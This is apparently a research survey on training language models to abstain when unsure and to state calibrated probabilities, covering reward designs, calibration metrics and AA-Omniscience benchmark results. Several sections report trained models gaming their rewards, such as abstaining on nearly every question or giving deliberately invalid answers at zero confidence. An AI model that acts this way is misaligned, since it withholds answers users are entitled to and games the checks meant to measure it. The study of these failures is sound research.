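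The researchers checked whether the models abstained on the right problems in competition mathematics. The copy of Qwen3.5-4B trained without a penalty solved 88.5% of all the problems, but only 33.6% of those that the penalty-1 copy declined and 75.2% of those that the penalty-10 copy declined. Abstaining on the problems that the penalty-10 copy declined was still better on average than answering them, because a penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 91%.

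Training a separate model for every penalty is inconvenient. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with varying penalties stated in the prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for separate models. Separate models can instead be queried in sequence, starting with the one that abstains most and moving to one that abstains less after each abstention. This solved 90.0% of the mathematics problems with an average of 1.58 queries, close to the 91.1% from a vote among 16 answers by the model trained without a penalty.

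### When a model stops answering altogether

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, a study from January 2026, show how sensitive training can be to the abstention reward. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. All figures after the first column are percentages:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen3-4B right | Wrong | Abstained |
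|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

The zeros in the first row make sense, since a random guess among four options already reaches the 25% threshold. Granite's abstaining on every question in the last row is harder to justify. With a reward of 0, it answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 of those right, or 71%. Those answers would also have scored better than abstaining at the 65% threshold, though the test had only about 100 questions.

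A model can sometimes get the most reward by abstaining on every question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a medical model with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, and it abstained on more than 99% of the questions. With that penalty, answering gets more reward on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 91% likely to be right, and no version of the model had been right on more than 87% of the questions it answered.

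In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), by contrast, training made a model withhold correct answers as well as wrong ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 70.1% of the school mathematics problems it answered, so a penalty of 2.34 (0.701/0.299) per wrong answer would cancel out its reward for right ones. When trained with four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With penalties below 2.34, it abstained on 1% to 3%.

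In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this collapse the "abstention trap" and trace it to the groups of responses that GRPO compares. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Training on these groups makes abstention more likely, even on questions that the model could have learned to answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. With batches of 64, their model soon abstained on everything and could not recover.

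The collapse can be temporary if the model still answers some questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10. Around step 80, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them. It continued to abstain on more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and did not start answering again.

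Gao and colleagues' remedy, also called KARL, estimates what the model knows during training instead of beforehand. If a group of answers contains at least one right answer, right answers score 1, while abstentions and errors both score -1. If it contains none, abstentions score 1. In the first stage, half the questions use a plain reward for right answers, which does not encourage abstention. In the second stage, every question uses the new rule. The mixture matters because a model trained only on the plain reward in the first stage completely stopped abstaining and never started again.

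In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also use the group of responses to judge difficulty. They compute *p̂*, the share of right answers among the responses that attempted one, and add 1 − 2*p̂* to the training signal for abstentions. This adjustment ranges from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. It changes sign at 50%, so it strengthens the push toward or away from abstaining without moving the threshold. They first added it to the reward, but that raised the group average on hard questions and weakened the signal for rare right answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points, so they now add it after computing the average.

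The evidence for TIAR is thin. TIAR beat ordinary three-outcome training on only 17 of 31 datasets, in a single run of 20 training steps. It boosts abstention most in groups without a right answer, which Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. It would take a longer run to see whether TIAR makes a collapse more likely.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the objective instead of the reward. A right answer earns 1, a safe fallback such as abstaining earns *c*, and an error earns 0, so the threshold is *c*. The researchers prove that with ordinary training, the signal fades as the model comes to choose one outcome almost every time. They replace the average reward with

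$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where *p*_S is the probability of success and *p*_E the probability of error. Suppose a model abstains so often that it gets a question right only 0.1% of the time, and *c* is 0.4. Moving another 0.1% from abstentions to right answers adds just 0.0006 to the average reward but 0.42 to the new objective, because a logarithm responds to the doubling. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore still has a strong incentive to try.

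The new objective also allows some guessing. If a model's attempts succeed with probability *p* below *c*, and it can't tell good attempts from bad ones, the objective is highest when the model abstains a fraction (*c* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With *c* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.1, abstaining 78% of the time maximizes the new objective, while always abstaining maximizes the average reward.

On the AIME mathematics competition, the method's most cautious setting lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 points. A sentence in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", set a single model to one of five levels of caution. Stated penalties had a weak effect in Reinforced Hesitation, but the studies differ in too many ways to show whether the wording or the objective made the difference. In Minesweeper, rewarding the model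 for surviving without finishing even raised its success rate, from 67.4% to 77.4%.

Inaccurate grading can also lead a model to abstain on nearly every question. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with a simple rule instead of a language model, their model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, so answering scored lower than it should have.

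By contrast, some models never start to abstain. Before reinforcement learning, the Granite model Jha and colleagues trained said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After training, it never abstained and got 66% right. The researchers first taught another copy to abstain by replacing a random 30% of its example answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that copy abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Only 57% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 66% for the copy that never abstained, so it had not learned when to abstain.

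### Keeping the answers that a model knows

Gao and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each version on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and also tested it on biomedical questions and multiple-choice school science. The figures are percentages of all questions, and the remainder are abstentions:

| Training | Searches right | Wrong | Biomedical right | Wrong | Science right | Wrong |
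|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 43.9 | 81.7 | 18.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 18.4 | 27.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| Two outcomes | 56.3 | 43.7 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 82.4 | 17.6 |
| Three outcomes, as in TruthRL | 34.9 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 4.0 | 71.9 | 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 57.7 | 9.5 | 80.0 | 10.9 |

KARL kept many more right answers than ordinary three-outcome training but made a few more errors. Its score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones, was higher on all three sets. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, its score was lower on the search questions. It got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, while the three-outcome model got 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong.

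On Llama's search questions, KARL was 13.6 points less accurate than two-outcome training, and on the biomedical questions it was 8.3 points less accurate. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that always guesses will sometimes be right by luck. Gao and colleagues say that KARL doesn't sacrifice accuracy, which is true on Llama's search questions compared with the untrained model.

An and Xu let the model answer every question and then add "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as an abstention. During training, the model answers each question ten times, and the system groups the answers by meaning. The model gets a reward for saying "sure" when at least five answers agree with the one it gave, and for saying "unsure" when fewer do. A separate reward for correctness discourages it from settling on the same wrong answer every time. The method avoids labelling whole questions as known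 or unknown, but it still rewards the model for saying "sure" about a repeated error.

Outside ParaRel, the training set, Llama 3 8B kept far more of its accuracy with this training than with R-Tuning (61.7% against 26.3% on trivia, and 52.4% against 14.6% on science). On ParaRel itself, the model trained with R-Tuning was better at choosing when to abstain.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that search for information. The training method gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the model usually got wrong, and lowers the reward when the model abstains too often across a batch.

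### Abstaining when the question is at fault

Some training teaches models to abstain from questions that nobody could answer, which is a different skill from recognising a gap in their own knowledge. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. A model earns a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on such a question and 1 if it also identifies what is missing. A second language model checks the explanation. The researchers report that their 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

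On questions that have an answer, Abstain-R1 gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". This prevents needless refusals, but it also means that a model scores higher by guessing than by saying "I don't know" whenever the question is complete, however little it knows. Abstain-R1 therefore trains models to spot faulty questions and could make guessing about obscure facts worse.

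Models often detect that a question is flawed but answer it anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) found that when Qwen3-4B explicitly noted a missing premise in its reasoning trace, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. Training on a single example cut that rate nearly tenfold. Probes detected missing premises equally well before and after training, so the training changed how the model used information it already had.

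### Whether abstention carries over to new subjects

Reinforcement learning transfers to other tasks better than imitation does, but not reliably. The TruthRL model that Wei and colleagues trained on factual questions made fewer errors on school mathematics (12.7%, down from 16.3%) and got slightly more right. But when Gao and colleagues trained a model with TruthRL's rewards, its accuracy on a varied set of reasoning tasks fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, compared with 62.5% for KARL. In the medical tests of Reinforced Hesitation, the model with a penalty of 1 declined about a quarter of the longer questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 4 points higher than without a penalty.

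*AbstentionBench* (2025) is a broader test, with 20 datasets of questions that are unanswerable for reasons such as a false premise or outdated information. Larger models did hardly any better on it than smaller ones, and reinforcement learning for right answers made models worse at abstaining. Arora and colleagues' model, trained only on mathematics, had an F1 score of 0.677 at its most cautious setting, compared with 0.590 for the ordinary chat version of a similar model. F1 penalises both missed and needless abstentions. However, most of the questions test whether a model notices a problem with the question, not whether it knows a fact.

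The evidence is weaker for facts that a model never saw. Most of the training studies count a question as unknown because the original model got it wrong, so their tests share the labelling problem. The AbstentionBench questions about events after the training cutoff come closer to testing unseen facts. Pan and colleagues found that R-Tuning was the best method on these questions for Qwen3-8B and the worst for Llama 3.1 8B, so the starting model mattered at least as much as the method. The pairs of real and invented names would be a better test, because a model couldn't pass it by recognising a type of question.

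A developer should also compare this training with simply filtering answers by a calibrated confidence estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this comparison with Qwen3-14B and warns that getting better at selecting answers is not evidence that a model will abstain reliably on other datasets.

### Small models and undisclosed methods

Most of the models in these studies have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. The main exception is Llama 3.3 70B, which Wei and colleagues trained with their three-outcome reward. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, training reduced its wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its right answers stayed at about 51%. On the same questions, GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, got more right (65%) but also more wrong (28%) than the trained Llama model.

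Larger models may need less of this training if they are already better at telling what they know. Qwen3-4B tolerated higher abstention rewards than the smaller Granite model, but two models from different developers can't establish a trend.

No laboratory appears to have published the labels or reward values it uses to teach a frontier model to abstain. Outsiders can sometimes see the results of such training. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains far more often on SimpleQA than its o4-mini did. That increase is much larger than any likely change in what the models knew, but it could have come from training on example answers, rewards or both.

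## Training models to state accurate probabilities

When a model abstains, the user learns only that its confidence fell below some threshold. Developers can instead train the model to give a probability with every answer, so that each user can choose a threshold. Most recent methods use reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence.

### Why rewarding only right answers harms calibration

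Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that writes "95%" beside a wild guess gets the same reward as one that writes "10%", so training never corrects the stated probability.

Training can also raise confidence indirectly. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single right response. The reward does nothing to preserve doubt, and the model may be just as certain on new problems that it gets wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this kind of reward, its average confidence on problems from AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

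Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide this damage because accuracy rises at the same time. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. But AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so after training its stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in July 2025. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

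$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The term subtracted from the reward is the Brier score for a single answer, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.1, the penalty for a wrong answer is only 0.01.

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

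$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The model therefore does best by reporting *q* = *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09. Claiming 100% confidence in the better answer would lower its expected reward to 0.20. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 avoids any calibration penalty but earns nothing, so an honest attempt with any chance of success is better.

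The square also makes the incentive to improve uneven. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925 to the expected reward, but raising it from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075. Under the ordinary reward, both improvements add 0.05. RLCR may therefore weaken the incentive to improve on very hard problems.

### Why a logarithmic penalty can backfire

The Brier penalty can never exceed 1. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit. It costs 4.6 to be wrong at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. If a right answer still earns 1, a model that reports its chances honestly can expect

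$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is 0 when *p* is 0 and then negative until *p* reaches about 65%. At *p* = 50%, for example, it is −0.19. The model would score higher by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0. A larger reward for right answers narrows the range in which this happens but can't eliminate it.

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

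The collapse did not occur on ordinary questions such as HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, where the logarithmic version was right 59.5% of the time with an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than the Brier version. Removing the reward for right answers did far more harm. A model trained on the calibration reward alone soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

### What RLCR achieved

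Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had to judge how much it could infer from incomplete evidence. The classifier in the table is a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the answering model's answers are right.

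| Trained on | Method | Same subject: correct | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
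| Mathematics | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On the training subject, RLCR greatly improved calibration and lost less than a point of accuracy. The separate classifier still ranked mathematics answers better, but it requires running a second large model. On other subjects, training only for correctness made calibration worse than in the untrained model, while RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's ECE.

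Most of the improvement comes from the reward. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The gain also depends on the starting model. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 with an OLMo 2 model but 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

### Separating the answer from the number

RLCR gives a whole response one reward, so a badly chosen confidence value reduces the credit for good reasoning. For example, a right answer stated with a confidence of 0.2 earns only 0.36. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration also conflict while a model is overconfident. Right answers tend to have higher confidence, so making them more likely raises average confidence when calibration requires it to fall. In their tests, a model trained with RLCR solved 32.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with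 40.0% for one trained only for correctness, and 26.7% of one set of programming problems, compared with 32.0%.

Their own method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), trains the answer and the number separately:

1. Sample eight responses to a question, each with reasoning, an answer and a confidence.
2. Reward the reasoning and answer only for correctness.
3. Set a target for each confidence that mixes *g*, the share of the eight answers that are right, with *z*, the outcome of that particular answer:

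$$t = \lambda g + (1-\lambda)z$$

4. Reward the confidence by −|*q* − *t*|, so that a smaller gap earns more.
5. Use each reward to adjust only the part of the response that it concerns.

If two of the eight answers are right and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.625 for the right answers and 0.125 for the wrong ones. Using the group's share of right answers makes the target less noisy than a single success or failure, and including each answer's own outcome teaches the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

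Across five mathematics tests, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, so its main advantage was accuracy. Without the separation in step 5, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

The absolute gap in step 4 is a questionable choice because it is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model in the example can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it honestly reported 0.25, its average gap from the targets would be 0.1875. Reporting 0.125 would reduce the average gap to 0.125, because the report would match the target three-quarters of the time. The reward favours probabilities that are too low on hard questions and too high on easy ones, although DCPO's measured calibration was good.

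RLCR doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B model, it got 65.3% right on mathematics with RLCR and 64.2% with correctness-only training. In their tests, DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR on mathematics but a worse AUROC.

### Why trained confidence bunches at a few values

Wang and colleagues reported in September 2026 that models state mostly high confidence before reinforcement learning, and that their confidence figures stay bunched at a few values during it. When Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had mainly shifted between a few common values to match its average success rate. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

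The cause is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model actually writes. If the model writes confidence value *i* with probability πᵢ, the training signal for that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where ηᵢ is the model's internal score for the value, *u*ᵢ is the value's expected reward and *J* is the average reward over all values. Suppose 0.3 would be the honest report but the model writes it once in 10,000 responses. With eight responses per question, 0.3 appears for fewer than one question in a thousand, so training has almost no chance to reinforce it.

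As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, which adds a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and that response's own outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right responses get 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average confidence still matches the success rate of 0.4.

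The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to imitate the confidence in every example but the reasoning only in correct ones, so that it doesn't learn bad reasoning along with low confidence.

The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics questions, the subject of training, and eight sets of general questions:

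| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics correct | ECE | AUROC | General correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
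| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

CalibSFT alone improved calibration on general questions but made the ranking of answers worse. Reinforcement learning afterwards more than reversed that loss. The combination also improved ECE and AUROC for the three other methods that Wang and colleagues tested.

For DCPO on mathematics, CalibSFT raised the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.619 to 0.976. This correlation is calculated across eight question sets, using each set's average confidence and its accuracy. At 0.976, ranking the sets by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. On the eight general sets, the correlation rose only from 0.548 to 0.643. AUROC, which is a better measure for single answers, improved less.

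### Separate estimates before and after reasoning

With DCPO's mixed target, one number describes both the question and the answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, June 2026) instead trains the model to give two estimates. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the target is the share of sampled answers that are right. After answering, it estimates whether that particular answer is right, and the target is 1 or 0. The reward adds squared-error terms for both estimates to the usual reward for a right answer.

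The early estimate needs to be trained on its own first. All the responses to a question share the same target for this estimate, so if the model writes similar numbers each time, the rewards for those numbers barely differ. The larger differences in reward between right and wrong answers then dominate training, and the early estimates collapse to a few values. The researchers therefore trained only the early estimate for the first 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter model.

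On mathematics, the smaller model's estimate after answering had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.059 for a simplified DCPO. For the larger model, the figures were 0.022, 0.029 and 0.027, so the advantage nearly disappeared. Accuracy was 0.9 and 1.6 points lower than with correctness-only training. A version of the larger model trained to state its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, because it stated nearly the same confidence for every problem.

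Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether the choice mattered. On mathematics, the swap slightly lowered the smaller model's ECE, to 0.024, but it raised ECE for both models on all three unfamiliar question sets. On trivia, the larger model's ECE was 0.256 with swapped targets and 0.111 with the original ones. The swap also changed which estimate got the head start, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

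### What the training and the numbers cost

RLCR's reward is trivial to compute, and DCPO reuses the group of responses that the training algorithm already samples. CalibSFT adds more computation because it needs 50 responses per question before reinforcement learning begins.

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images to give separate confidence figures for what it sees and how it reasons. To check whether a description depends on the image, the method processes the description again with 80% of the image masked. This extra pass added 15 seconds (11%) to a 140-second training step for an 8-billion-parameter model. The pass only measures visual certainty, so text-only methods don't need it.

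Stating a probability takes only a few tokens, but RLCR's written analysis takes more. On HotpotQA, responses averaged 249 tokens with RLCR and 92 with correctness-only training. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens and ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training. The full analysis would more than double the wait for a short factual answer but add only about 2% to an 8,000-token reasoning trace.

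### A probability or an abstention

The three-outcome rewards in the previous section train a model to use one confidence threshold for answering. If the model states a probability instead, a doctor can reject answers below 95%, while someone looking for leads can accept answers at 30%. Damani and colleagues also trained a model to abstain, giving it half a point for abstaining, then had it answer every question and state its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. The comparison favours RLCR because the abstaining model had not been trained to state probabilities, but it shows that learning one threshold doesn't teach a model to state accurate probabilities across the whole scale.

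A model trained this way still makes things up. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the model trained only for correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The 25% is a useful warning, but a reader who ignores it is left with a false name, which the model could have avoided by abstaining.

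A user's threshold also works only if the model's confidence stays accurate on unfamiliar questions, and so far it does so only partly. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.06 on trivia. On SimpleQA, it got 12% right with an average confidence of roughly 46%, going by its ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, which has everyday multiple-choice questions, it got 91% right with an average confidence of roughly 61%. Accuracy differed by 79 points between these two sets but confidence by only about 15, much like the hard-easy effect in untrained models, so a threshold of 60% would mean something quite different on each set.

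The model's probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. If a question has only one right answer, the probabilities of its possible answers can't add up to more than 1. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, the RLCR model's confidence in the different answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on unfamiliar datasets. The totals were even higher after training that rewarded only correctness.

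Later methods have reduced the problem but not solved it. With CALIBER, the 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.025 on GPQA's science questions, compared with 0.130 for RLCR. But on SimpleQA, both CALIBER models got about 5% of answers right, while their average confidences were roughly 35% and 45%. After CalibSFT, all five reinforcement learning methods had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.19 on general questions. Their AUROCs on those questions were 0.63 to 0.74, which would limit how well any threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones, even if the confidences were rescaled.

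Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of visual mathematics problems, which made the problems unanswerable. The RLCR model's average confidence fell from 94% only to 53%. With separate training for visual confidence, average confidence fell from 83% to 22%.

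## How often current models admit not knowing

Since laboratories don't publish how they train a model to handle questions it can't answer, outsiders have to test the finished model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions released in November 2025. Models answer from memory, without a search engine or documents, and may say they don't know.

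### How the AA-Omniscience test works

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unsuitable ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases fit that description, so the revised version asks for a Privy Council case from 2020. GPT-5 removed a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of programming.

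The researchers also tried the questions on models from several laboratories and kept the set hard for them. Models' error rates on AA-Omniscience are therefore likely to be much higher than on everyday questions.

The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A second model grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the response counts as not attempted.

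Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *a* the number of abstentions. The test has two main measures besides accuracy:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

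### What the two measures hide

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' results page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% it didn't answer correctly, was therefore about 57%. Rounding in the published figures could put the true rate anywhere from 51% to 63%. Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than any other model, but it abstained or answered in part on only about 9%.

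The same calculation gives the right result for Fable 5.1, an earlier model tested on the old questions. Artificial Analysis listed its accuracy as 67% and its net score as 43, which imply a hallucination rate of 24/33, or 73%. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a rate of 72.6%.

Gemini 4 Carbon must have abstained much more often. Three settings of Fable 5.2 took the top three places, and the lowest of them had a net score of 64, so Carbon scored at most 64. Since Carbon's hallucination rate was 4%, its accuracy was at most about 66%, and it must have abstained or given a partial answer on at least about a third of the questions.

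A model can have Fable 5.2's scores and still make good use of its uncertainty. Suppose a model is certain of its answers to 61 questions out of 100, has a 60% chance of being right on each of another 30, and has no idea about the last nine. To maximise its net score, it should answer the first 91. On average, it would get 61 + 18 = 79 right and 12 wrong, for a net score of 67 and a hallucination rate of 57%. If it also declined the 30 uncertain questions, its hallucination rate would fall to zero, but it would lose the 18 extra right answers and its net score would drop to 61. Checking whether Fable 5.2 behaves like this would require its confidence in each answer, which the test doesn't collect.

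The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. In every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 gets 12 wrong and doesn't fully answer nine, so its rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it answered five of those nine correctly and still got the same 12 wrong, its rate would rise to 12 out of 16, or 75%.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, shows the opposite pattern. Jackson and colleagues found that its accuracy was 16% but its hallucination rate was 26%, one of the lowest in their test. These figures imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and abstained or gave partial answers on the other 62%. It often admitted not knowing, but 58% of its full answers were wrong, compared with 13% for Fable 5.2.

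A person who has just received an answer needs this last figure, the share of given answers that are wrong. The hallucination rate is more useful for choosing a model that will hand off questions it can't answer to a search tool or a person. Jackson and colleagues suggest using models like Haiku this way, but most of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, so it would still have needed to hand off many more of these questions.

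### Change since November 2025

When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, its hallucination rate was 88%, so it led because it answered more questions correctly, not because it guessed less. The table shows how several models have progressed. Some figures are calculated from the published ones, and the last column leaves out partly correct answers.

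| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov. 2025 | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Nov. 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov. 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov. 2025 | 54% | 41% | 13 | 88% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept. 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% | 26% |
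| Claude Fable 5.2 | Dec. 2026, new questions | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% | 13% |

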